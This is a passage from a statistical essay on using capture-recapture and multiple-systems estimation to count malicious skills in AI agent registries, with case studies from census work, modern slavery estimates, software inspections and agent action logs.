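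For each project, the model was also given only up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide code elsewhere or write convincing documentation. The sample also omits ClawHub, where other researchers had found many malicious skills. The 113 repositories that could not be downloaded are missing too, and some of them may have disappeared because they were malicious.

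Two researchers checked the result by inspecting 20 randomly chosen repositories. Two of the repositories were no longer available, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. That result is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%. Even at that rate, only about 360 of the 2,370 skills would be malicious, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the double flags were wrong, but the exact figure of 0.52% is not well established.

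The review of 3,000 pairings cost about $24, so the same check on all 8,402 flagged skills would cost about $70. It would remove many false alarms before anyone calculates an estimate or starts a manual review, but it would not prove which skills are malicious.

### Error rates from a labelled test

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured scanners' errors directly. They collected 700 skills with known labels, used 560 to set thresholds and develop their own system, and tested everything on the other 140:

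| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 26 | 17 | 28% |
| YARA, with public malware rules | 73 | 49 | 82% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 68 | 5 | 8% |

The paper's own system combines pattern matching, a run in an isolated environment and a review by several language models. It did much better than Cisco's scanner running with a language model, but it used a far larger model for the final decision, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from its design.

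These rates do not carry over directly to a registry. With a false-alarm rate of 55%, Cisco's scanner would flag more than half of any large collection even if every skill in it were harmless, but it flagged only 14% of the skills it scanned on Skills.sh. The threshold may explain the difference, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a flag, or the harmless test skills may have been unusually hard to judge. Some labels may also be wrong, because two thirds of the benign test skills came from a curated public list and nobody had independently checked that they were safe.

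Precision is even less transferable because it depends on how common malicious skills are. In the test, where 57% of the skills were malicious, 93% of the new system's flags were correct. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, the same system would flag 85 of those and 825 harmless skills, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. Capture-recapture with two independent scanners of this quality would give an estimate of about 5,900 malicious skills instead of 100. Flags therefore need to be confirmed before they are used in capture-recapture, even if the scanner is good by current standards.

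### One item or several

Combining lists from different sources requires record linkage, which means deciding which records describe the same item. This step was unnecessary for the five scanners on Skills.sh because they examined the same catalogue entries. Missed matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low. In the example of two teams whose lists of 100 and 80 skills share 20, five false matches would raise the overlap to 25 and lower the estimate from 400 to 320.

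No single matching rule avoids both errors:

| Records match if they have the same | One item becomes several when | Several items become one when |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A publisher renames it | Publishers choose the same common name |
| Repository address | Someone copies it to another repository | One repository holds many skills |
| Hash of all files | Anyone edits a character or releases a new version | Almost never |
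| Hash of the instructions only | Anyone edits the instructions | Skills have the same instructions but different scripts |
| Nearly the same text | Someone rewrites or translates it | Skills come from the same template |

Names are especially unreliable for matching records because different skills can share one. *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of skill listings, found that 46.3% of skills shared a name with at least one other listing, ignoring capitalization and special characters. Repository addresses can miss duplicates when someone copies a skill elsewhere. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) explains that developers often reuse a skill by copying and editing its SKILL.md file, and that registries do not record where the copy came from. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) nevertheless had to use these identifiers, removing duplicates within a marketplace by name and repository address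 together, and duplicates between marketplaces by repository address.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) instead identified duplicates by comparing hashes of the standardised text in each skill's SKILL.md file. Removing these duplicates, along with very short and non-English skills, reduced 224,270 skills from two marketplaces to 175,891. Matching on instructions alone can miscount malicious skills. If an attacker copies a popular skill's instructions exactly and changes only the accompanying script, this method treats the original and the malicious copy as one skill.

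Different versions of a skill raise a similar problem. If one list contains the third version and another contains the fourth, matching by a hash of all the files will count them as different skills. Matching by catalogue entry counts them as one, but the malicious code may be in only one of the two versions. The analyst has to decide in advance whether to count malicious versions or skills that have ever been malicious.

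### Finding near-copies

Near-duplicate detection measures how much text two files share. A program splits each file into short overlapping pieces, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct shingles that appear in both files divided by the number in the two files combined. Comparing every pair of files in full would take too long, so MinHash reduces each file to a short signature. It converts the file's shingles to numbers with a hash function, keeps the smallest number, and repeats this with many other hash functions. The probability that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching numbers in their signatures estimates that similarity.

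*SkillCenter* used this method on skills from GitHub and found 8,966 exact duplicates and 258,438 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. One Anthropic skill for PowerPoint files had 41 identical copies across 35 repositories. The number of pairs is much larger than the number of redundant skills, because 41 copies make 820 pairs. A single family of about 720 near-copies could produce all 258,438.

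The method also matches items that are not copies. *SkillCenter* reports similar pairs among skills made from unrelated scientific articles, which resembled each other only because they contained the same automatically generated script. The method might also count the 85 malicious skills that one publisher made from a template as a single item, which would be reasonable for counting attacks but wrong for counting dangerous listings.

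Two very similar skills may not be equally safe. A long file remains almost identical to the original after someone adds one line that sends the user's passwords to an attacker. It is therefore safer to confirm which items are malicious before merging near-copies, and to merge only the confirmed items.

### Combining several clues

Probabilistic linkage weighs several pieces of evidence about each pair of records. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard version in 1969. For each field, the analyst estimates how often the values agree when two records describe the same item and how often they agree when the records describe different items. The ratio of the first frequency to the second shows how strongly agreement favours a match.

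Suppose names agree for 90% of true matches and 1% of other pairs, so agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 90. Suppose copying also makes the publishers differ for 40% of true matches, while they differ for nearly all other pairs. A difference in publisher then multiplies the odds by about 0.4. Lists of 100 and 80 skills make 8,000 possible pairs, and if 20 are true matches, the odds that a random pair matches are about 1 to 400. A pair with the same name and different publishers has odds of 90 × 0.4 / 400, or about an 8% probability of being a match. If the descriptions also agree, and such agreement is 800 times as common among true matches as among other pairs, the odds become 72 to 1.

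Analysts usually accept pairs with high odds, reject pairs with low odds and have people check those in between. Multiplying the ratios assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among true matches and among other pairs. This assumption often fails for skills. Someone who copies a skill and keeps its name will probably keep its description too, and two different skills made from one template may share both.

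### Correcting for linkage errors

Ding and Fienberg (1994), in *Dual system estimation of census undercount in the presence of matching error*, showed how to adjust a two-list estimate for both types of linkage error. Let *α* be the probability that the analyst links two records of the same item. Let *β* be the probability that the analyst wrongly links a record on the first list when the second list has no record of that item. The expected number of links, *m*\*, is

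*m*\* = *αm* + *β*(*n*₁ − *m*),

so the true overlap is approximately

*m* = (*m*\* − *βn*₁) / (*α* − *β*).

For the lists of 100 and 80, suppose *α* is 75% and *β* is 2%. The analyst would expect 16.6 links, which would give an estimate of 482 without correction. The correction recovers the overlap of 20 and the estimate of 400. But it depends on accurate error rates. If the analyst wrongly believed that *α* was 90%, the corrected estimate would still be about 482.

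Those rates usually come from a rematch study, in which people carefully link a sample of the records again. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* uses such a study more simply, by estimating the number of missed matches minus the number of false ones and adding the result to the overlap. In simulations with 1,000 items, linkage errors made the uncorrected estimates up to 4.5% too high, and the correction removed almost all of that excess. The standard error was about two to three times as large as with perfect linkage, because the rematch covered only 10% or 20% of the first list.

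Ding and Fienberg (1996), in *Multiple sample estimation of population and census undercount*, later adapted the correction to several lists and to log-linear models. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, extended it to medical records. They treated a mistyped record like an animal that has lost its tag, because either one makes a known individual look new.

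Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, try to avoid manual checking by counting the links each record receives. If the other list were complete and free of duplicates, a record with no links would be a missed match, and a record with three links would have at least two false ones. They infer the error rates from the distribution of these counts, and extend the model to cases where both lists are incomplete. The model assumes that two records of different items seldom both resemble the same third record, which would not hold for large families of skills made from one template.

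The estimate of 448,000 public skills in March 2026 relied on exact hashes to match marketplace skills with those on GitHub, so linkage error could change it noticeably. If edits had caused the hashes to miss a tenth of the true matches, the corrected estimate would be about 403,000. If they had missed a quarter, it would be about 336,000. Merging near-copies within each source would shorten both lists and change the estimate again. The number of missed matches can't be determined from the published counts, but carefully rematching a few hundred randomly chosen skills would give a usable estimate of it.

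## The assumption that the data cannot test

Estimating how many dangerous items all the lists missed requires an identifying assumption, which links the items on no list to the items on at least one. This would be true even if every flag and every match were correct. Two analysts can fit the same counts equally well but reach very different totals because they make different identifying assumptions.

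### The odds ratio between two lists

Suppose two lists of confirmed malicious skills have 50 skills in common, and each has another 200 that the other lacks. Write *x*₁₁ for the number on both lists, *x*₁₀ and *x*₀₁ for the numbers on only one, and *x*₀₀ for the unseen cell. The odds ratio *θ* is the odds of being on the second list for skills on the first, divided by the same odds for skills not on the first. It equals *x*₁₁*x*₀₀ / (*x*₁₀*x*₀₁), so

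*x*₀₀ = *θ* × *x*₁₀ × *x*₀₁ / *x*₁₁.

| Odds ratio | Unseen skills | 95% interval for the unseen skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 285 to 562 | 850 |
| 1 (independence) | 800 | 570 to 1,123 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,139 to 2,247 | 2,050 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 1,709 to 3,370 | 2,850 |

Every row reproduces the three known counts exactly, so the counts give no reason to prefer any one row. The intervals allow only for random variation in the counts. With a hundred times as many skills in each group, the interval under independence would narrow to about 77,300 to 82,800 unseen skills, but odds ratios from 0.5 to 3 would still give estimates from 40,000 to 240,000.

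### The same problem with three lists

With three lists, the log-linear model assumes that the odds ratio between the first two lists is the same for items on the third list as for items missing from it. If the ratio is *k* times as large for items missing from the third list, the true number of items on none of the lists is *k* times the model's estimate.

For the raw flags on ClawHub, that estimate was about 18,000, based on an odds ratio of 1.45 between VirusTotal and static analysis. If the odds ratio were half as large among the skills that SkillSpector did not flag, the unseen cell would be 9,000. If it were 2.56, all 31,853 unflagged skills would belong to the population. That value is plausible, since the odds ratio between static analysis and SkillSpector is about the same size.

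Binette and Steorts, in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, work out how large the error is. Let *p*₀ be the share of the population on no list and *γ* the true value of the highest interaction, which the model sets to zero. In large samples the relative error of the estimated total is

*p*₀ × (e^*γ* − 1).

The estimate always includes the items that somebody found, so when *γ* is negative, it can fall short by at most the share *p*₀. When *γ* is positive, the overestimate has no such limit.

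Unequal visibility is one common reason for *γ* to differ from zero. In an example from Binette and Steorts, an item's chance of being on each list averages one in nine but varies widely between items. Two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the estimate is only 56% of the true total. By the same formula, a third such list would raise the estimate to about 82%. Lists beyond the third add little. When Binette and Steorts held the unseen share at about three quarters, the error was almost the same with six lists as with three.

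There is still a case for the assumption. In 1995, an international group of epidemiologists argued that the highest interaction is more likely to be close to zero than the lower ones are. Their argument is a reason to prefer the log-linear model to plain independence, but it doesn't show how close to zero the interaction is in any particular registry.

### Two populations with the same counts

*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that the problem persists even when the lists have no influence on each other. If some items are easier to find than others, reasonable models can predict practically identical data from populations of very different sizes, and a larger sample does not help to choose between them.

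A small example shows how this happens. Three independent lists cover one of two possible populations, and a given skill is equally likely to be on each list:

- 1,120 malicious skills, of which 700 have a 10% chance of being on each list and 420 have a 50% chance
- 800 malicious skills, of which 700 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 70% chance

Both populations produce, on average, 328 skills on one list, 176 on two and 53 on all three. The first leaves 563 skills unseen and the second leaves 243. The log-linear formula gives a total of about 900, which is too low for the first population and too high for the second. Chao's lower bound is 760, which is correct for both but may be far too low to be useful. Adding a fourth or fifth list would separate these two populations, but other pairs of populations would still produce matching counts.

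Assuming a particular shape for the distribution of visibility can remove the ambiguity. *On identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini), a reply to Link, proves that the data determine the population size within several commonly used families of distributions. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) accepts that this can work within a family but points out that the data cannot show which family is correct. For scanners, nobody has a good reason to believe that the visibility of malicious skills follows one family rather than another.

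Without an assumed distribution of detection probabilities, the data support only a minimum. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) proved in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that estimates based on the full likelihood then converge to the sharpest lower bound the data allow, not to the true number.

### Stating the identifying assumption

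Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain the difficulty by splitting the data into two parts. The first is the number of items found on at least one list. This number depends on both the total number of items and the chance that an item is on at least one list, so 557 known skills could be 60% of 928 or 40% of 1,393. The second is how the known items divide among the possible combinations of lists, which the total does not affect. An identifying assumption is a rule for calculating the chance that an item is on no list from the share of known items in each combination.

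Their example is the killing of civilians in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Four lists together contain 4,400 victims. Three come from interviews with refugees, conducted by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the fourth comes from exhumations. Assuming that the highest-order interaction among the four lists is zero gives an estimated total of 16,941, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent gives 9,691, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. Both analyses reproduce the observed counts exactly.

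Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because they can defend it from the history of the lists. The two organisations interviewed refugees in mostly the same places, and neither tried to include or exclude people the other had spoken to. The first assumption is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and it is hard to think of any fact about refugee interviews that would make this more or less likely. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that an analyst who can't justify any identifying assumption should publish no estimate.

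Most analyses of scanner data would have trouble following that strict advice. With two scanners, an analyst can at least investigate whether they share rules, training data or threat reports, but with five, hardly anyone could say whether the five-way interaction is likely to be positive or negative.

### Britain's estimate of modern slavery

Analysts often use the data to choose which interactions to include, then report the chosen model's interval as if they had known the model in advance. A long dispute over estimates of modern slavery in the UK shows how much uncertainty this can hide.

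In 2014 the Home Office published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, which the statistician Bernard Silverman had made from the records of police, charities, local authorities and other bodies. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) then presented the method to a wider audience. The five-list version of the data contains 2,744 people, of whom 221 are on more than one list and only seven are on three or more.

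Their procedure starts by assuming the lists are independent. At each step it adds the pairwise interaction that most improves the model's score, and it stops when the next one is not statistically significant. With five lists, it kept six of the ten possible interactions and estimated 11,313 victims, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, kept all ten pairwise interactions and got almost the same estimate, 11,233, but an interval more than four times as wide, from 6,155 to 20,761. Dropping an interaction sets it to exactly zero, although on such sparse lists an interaction can be large without being statistically significant. The procedure might also have selected a different model if the records had been slightly different. The narrower interval does not account for either source of uncertainty.

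To measure the effect, they generated 10,000 artificial datasets from the model with all ten interactions, in which the true unseen cell was 8,432. When they fitted all ten interactions to each dataset, the intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time. The selection procedure's intervals contained it only 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate of the unseen cell was 12,193.

Their second objection was that both models leave out interactions among three or more lists. When they started with all the pairwise and three-way interactions and removed the least useful ones, they estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap the published one. They also simulated data with three-way interactions and a true unseen cell of 648, and none of the selection procedure's 10,000 intervals contained that value. This simulated truth is only one possibility, because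 the model it came from gave the unseen cell an interval of 7 to 61,629. The simulation shows what would happen if such interactions existed, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020) describe the main arguments of that defence in *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"*. By their account, the defenders said that the method was widely accepted, that the criticism would disqualify the whole field of statistical modelling, and that a fair simulation would have used a world in which the four dropped interactions really were absent. The critics replied that an interval should be reliable whichever interactions are present. They are right about that, but the 39.1% figure comes from one imagined world and would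 be different in others.

In the same answer, the critics compared how well the two models fit the data. Two common scores for this, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The model that gave the estimate of 5,552 has the better Akaike score (123.6 against 127.6), while the published model has the better Bayesian score (198.6 against 224.2). We therefore can't tell from the fit whether the UK had about 5,500 victims or about 11,300.

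Silverman's later paper, *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020), found similar instability when it fitted all 1,024 models with pairwise interactions to the five lists. Most models gave estimates near the published one, but a second cluster gave much larger totals. The software's default plot had left out this cluster as outliers, even though it included the model with the best Bayesian score. Leaving out the list of reports from the general public, which are hard to match with other records, made the cluster disappear. In Dutch data, merging the two smallest lists more than doubled the estimate from the selection procedure.

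Binette and Steorts tested a newer version of the procedure, which allows for selection. With a significance threshold of 0.02, it gave an interval of about 10,000 to 15,000 for the UK. A very slightly smaller threshold widened the interval to between 10,000 and 30,000, and adding or removing a few victims could have a similar effect. They call the narrow interval a fluke. But they found that several methods broadly agreed, and they recommend reporting how the results change instead of abandoning the approach.

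The dispute did settle the point about selection. The original estimate's author and the defence's lead author both co-wrote *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2020). In the one simulation where the paper checked unadjusted intervals, they contained the true value 61.4% of the time. The paper's correction repeats the selection on many resampled datasets. This raised the figure to 90% in one example and gives an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 for the UK.

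The three-way interactions remain unsettled, and the data could hardly settle them because only seven people were on three or more lists. The critics showed that the lists can't support an estimate as precise as 10,000 to 13,000, but no one showed that this range was wrong.

Whitehead and colleagues would rather track the number of known victims, a figure whose limitations are at least obvious. In the published discussion of Silverman's paper, Jessica Decker Sparks of the University of Nottingham objected that this count leaves out the people hardest to reach, such as fishers held on vessels at sea. The same choice arises with malicious skills. A count of known malicious skills is easy to check, but it can double simply because scanners get better.

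Official opinion moved towards the critics in March 2020, when the Office for National Statistics recommended not repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources, the reliance on administrative records and problems with the statistical model. Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a review for the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, still considers the method alongside surveys and newer techniques.

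### Remedies and what they cost

A sensitivity analysis repeats the estimate under different assumptions. For Kosovo, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues thought the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists might be positively dependent, because Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from refugees' reports of abuses. With an odds ratio of 1.25 between the lists, the estimate rises from 9,691 to 11,588, and with 1.43 it rises to 12,942. Reaching 16,941 would take an odds ratio of about 2. Readers can see how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, but they are left with several estimates.

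An analyst who can put limits on the odds ratio can combine those answers into one interval. In the example with 50 shared skills, suppose the odds ratio is between 1 and 3. The combined interval runs from the lower end of the interval for an odds ratio of 1 to the upper end of the interval for 3, which gives 570 to 3,370 unseen skills. If the odds ratio is within the limits, this interval will contain the true number at least 95% of the time, but it is five times as wide as the interval under independence.

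The limits have to come from other evidence, such as items whose status is already known. ClawHub's reviewing system judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal and static analysis both flagged 22 of them, VirusTotal alone flagged 128, static analysis alone flagged 4, and neither flagged 52. The odds ratio is therefore 22 × 52 / (128 × 4), or 2.2, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.8. Even with a verdict on every skill, 206 malicious ones are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

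Recording more about each item can remove some of the dependence between the lists. IOPS's *Methods & Statistics* describes how covariates, or recorded characteristics of the items, replace independence with the weaker assumption that the lists are independent among items with the same characteristics. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious skills, each of two teams found 80% of the crude skills and 20% of the disguised ones, and the estimate was 735. If the analyst knows which skills are crude and which are disguised, each group can be estimated separately. This gives 400 × 400 / 320 = 500 crude skills and 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 disguised ones, for the correct total of 1,000.

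Grouping items by many characteristics, such as file types, length and the age of the publisher's account, makes the groups too small to estimate separately. A machine-learning model can instead predict, for a known item with characteristics *z*, its chance *q*₁(*z*) of being on the first list, *q*₂(*z*) of being on the second and *q*₁₂(*z*) of being on both. If the lists are independent among items with the same *z*, each known item represents *q*₁*q*₂ / *q*₁₂ items in the population, including itself. Adding these numbers across all known items estimates the total, but any errors in the predictions carry over into the estimate.

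Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, developed an estimator that largely cancels such errors. It multiplies each weight by

*Y*₁ / *q*₁ + *Y*₂ / *q*₂ − *Y*₁*Y*₂ / *q*₁₂,

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are 1 if the item is on that list and 0 if not. When the predictions are right, this factor averages 1 and changes nothing. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 10% too high, the simple weights overestimate the total by 21%, whereas the corrected ones underestimate it by 1%. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) extends the approach to incomplete records, with deaths in Gaza as its application.

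The correction deals with badly estimated probabilities but not with characteristics that nobody recorded. If disguised skills look like any others in the recorded data, the doubly robust estimate will be too low for the same reason as the simple one. A registry can record file types and account ages for every skill it lists, but it can't record how well a publisher has hidden an attack, because the scanners have failed to detect that.

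Model averaging weights each model by its support from the data and from a prior distribution, so the interval includes uncertainty about which interactions exist. On the UK data, however, Binette and Steorts found that reasonable changes to the prior could greatly alter both the estimate and the width of the interval. Every model in their average also set the highest interaction to zero, so the interval does not account for the possibility that this assumption is false.

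### What an interval for a registry should state

Anyone who reports an interval for a tool registry should state its identifying assumption clearly enough that someone who knows the scanners could dispute it. They should also give the limits on dependence, the reason for those limits, and whether the interval allows for the choice of model. They should report the number of confirmed items alongside the interval, because that count needs no identifying assumption.

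For ClawHub, such a statement could read as follows. Of the 67,453 skills public on 31 May 2026, VirusTotal or static analysis flagged 154 that the registry's reviewing system judged malicious. If the odds ratio between the two scanners' flags on malicious skills is between 1 and 3, the 95% interval for the total number of malicious skills is 162 to 360, or 0.24% to 0.53% of the registry. The lower limit of 1 reflects the expectation that both scanners tend to miss the same well-hidden attacks, and the upper limit of 3 is a judgement. The analysis used a single statistical model, so the interval does not need to allow for model selection, but it does not account for mistakes in the reviewing system's verdicts.

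Under independence alone, the interval would be 162 to 222. A reader who thinks the odds ratio could be as high as 5 can raise the upper limit from 360 to about 500.

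## Trials in which the true number was known

To find out whether an identifying assumption holds, researchers need more than the lists. They can run a trial in which someone knows the true total but the estimator does not use it. Software engineers have run such trials since the 1990s on documents whose defects they had already counted, and a November 2026 study did the same for the actions of AI agents. Most errors were underestimates, and the errors were largest when there were few lists or when the lists tended to miss the same things.

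### Reviewers as lists

In a software inspection, several people separately read a design or code and note its defects. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs treated each reviewer's notes as a list and used the overlaps to estimate how many defects none of them had found. Inspections suit capture-recapture better than registries do, because all the reviewers read the same fixed document. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average, which leaves many to estimate.

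Eick's team applied the method to 13 review sessions, but as Takamatsu and colleagues point out, nobody knew the true number of defects. The team could only ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers said they did.

In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and measuring what share of them testers found. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found about half of the real ones. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If so, testers find a larger share of the planted defects than of the real ones, and the method underestimates the number of real defects.

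*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) avoided both problems. It used experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which professionals inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions. The defects were natural ones that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. One document, for a cash machine, had 29 defects in 17 pages. To see how the number of reviewers mattered, the researchers formed every possible team from the people who had read each document. Six readers, for example, make 15 pairs.

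The typical estimate was too low for every team size. No method was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four reviewers. With three, one of the better methods typically underestimated the number of defects by more than 27%. With four or five reviewers, the methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others typically had errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators had the smallest typical error, but they occasionally gave about four times the true number of defects.

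Briand and colleagues therefore recommended another estimator, the jackknife. It asks how many fewer defects the team would have found without one of its members. With *T* reviewers and *f*₁ defects that only one person found, leaving out a reviewer loses *f*₁ / *T* defects on average. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1 / *T* as the team grows, the number still missing is *T* − 1 times that loss, so the estimate is

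*N̂* = number found + [(*T* − 1) / *T*] × *f*₁.

This is the simplest version of the jackknife. Others also use the number of defects found twice, three times and so on. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious skills, three teams each found 80% of the crude skills and 20% of the disguised ones. Together they found 740, and only one team found 240 of those. The jackknife gives an estimate of 900, which is closer to the truth than Chao's lower bound of 820.

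### How far the inspection results can be trusted

Researchers mostly accepted the recommendation. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife. But Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008), using data from 73 inspectors, got better results from estimators based on sample coverage, the share of future detections that would be of defects already found. Padberg (2002) called the existing estimates "far too unreliable", citing two of the trials with known defects.

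The direction of the error is more consistent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimation in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute it to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy. A likely cause is that some items are easier to find than others.

Analysts could scale up their estimates if these were always too low by the same proportion. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tried to correct estimates using the errors from other inspections. They found theoretical limits to this approach, and their data confirmed them. They also mention a study in which the inspection teams guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of the guesses was zero.

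An estimate that is too low may still be good enough for a decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections with two reviewers under 48 sets of conditions and checked whether each estimate led to the right choice about inspecting the document again. Chapman's version of the two-list formula did best and beat the usual practice of never reinspecting. A registry could similarly use an estimate to decide whether enough malicious skills probably remain to justify another scan.

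The threshold of four reviewers does not apply to scanners. The NASA reviewers were professionals whose abilities differed little, whereas SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many ClawHub skills as static analysis did. The documents were also small, with 15 to 29 defects each, and many of the simulated teams shared members, so the results provide less independent evidence than the number of teams suggests. The trials also provide little evidence about interval coverage, which is how often a method's 95% interval contains the true number in repeated use. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) observed that most of the research had tested only the estimates themselves.

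### Counting the actions missing from logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes a much larger trial, mainly of interval coverage. Theodoro counted actions by AI agents, meaning tool calls that changed something or sent data out. A separate program kept a complete ledger of these actions, which supplied the true number but was not used in the estimate.

The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and captured them in three incomplete logs. Two were telemetry logs, one written by the program making each call and one by the program receiving it. Each telemetry log travelled through its own relay, and Theodoro shut down both relays together for 15 to 45 seconds in every run. The third log recorded the final state of the system, including any messages sent. It did not depend on the relays, but it missed actions that later actions had overwritten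 or undone.

The estimate treats the two telemetry logs as one list and the final state as the other, then applies the Lincoln-Petersen formula. Theodoro's totals give these averages per run:

| Where the action appears | Actions per run |
|---|---|
| Telemetry and final state | 167 |
| Telemetry only | 109 |
| Final state only | 33 |
| Neither | 23 |

The formula estimates the last number as 109 × 33 / 167, or about 22. The estimate is close because the two lists were almost independent on average, although individual runs varied. The final state showed 59.6% of the actions missing from both telemetry logs and 60.4% of the others.

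The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed, or 97%. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs that had failed checks on timing and completeness. Counting all 23 as misses gives 269 out of 300, or 90%. That is probably too harsh, since most of the exclusions occurred when the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Twenty of the 23 left a full record, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those.

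The median error was about 4 actions, compared with 22 for counting every action that appeared in any log. Theodoro also looked for gaps in the numbering of the calls, which gave a median error of 14. That method did not use the final state, so part of the difference comes from its having less information.

When the estimate used only the two telemetry logs, without the final state, its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, almost as many as the 56 that both logs had lost. Yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide. The result is this extreme because both relays always failed together, and logs with separate causes of failure would do better. Two scanners that use the same malware rules have a similar problem to the two logs.

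The experiment used one computer, one arrangement of logs and one kind of outage. Its runs reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 separate trials would. Theodoro designed the tasks so that the final state would hide about two fifths of the actions. The results show that the method can work when the lists fail for different reasons, but they don't show how often real lists meet that condition.

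### How wide the interval needed to be

The main experiment used a wider interval than the standard Chapman interval because an outage removes a run of consecutive records, so the losses are not independent. To determine how much wider it should be, Theodoro measured how much the pattern of recorded and missing actions varied between sessions. If the variation is four times what chance would produce, the interval becomes about twice as wide. The standard Chapman interval, calculated from the same two lists, contained the true number in only 250 of the 277 runs.

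A registry could make the same adjustment by publisher, since one publisher's skills may all be found or missed together. But the adjustment relies on differences between groups, so it can't account for a blind spot that affects every group equally.

Theodoro also tested an interval that allows the odds ratio between the lists to be anywhere from 1 up to a chosen limit, the approach suggested earlier for ClawHub. The limits were chosen after the results were known:

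| Highest odds ratio allowed | Runs in which the interval was right, of 277 | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 250 | 24 actions |
| 1.25 | 263 | 32 actions |
| 1.5 | 271 | 40 actions |
| 2 | 271 | 57 actions |

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 widened the interval, but it did not contain the true number more often. Four of the six remaining failures were overestimates, and correcting them would have required an odds ratio below 1. In half the runs, the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29. The corresponding ratio for VirusTotal and static analysis on ClawHub's malicious skills was 2.2, so a limit of 1.5 would probably be too low there.

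### When losses are not random

In earlier experiments, Theodoro started with complete logs of agents handling customer orders or maintaining computer systems. A program then deleted some of the records, and a log-linear model estimated the original number from three logs. With random losses and exact matching, the 95% intervals were right about 95% of the time. Other conditions did much worse:

| Condition | Interval coverage |
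|---|---|
| Inexact matching, customer orders | 89.3% |
| Inexact matching, computer systems | 40.1% |
| One twentieth of records duplicated in all three logs | 9.4% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that the final state does not show | 18.7% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% |
| Each session's loss rate shared by all three logs | 19.4% |

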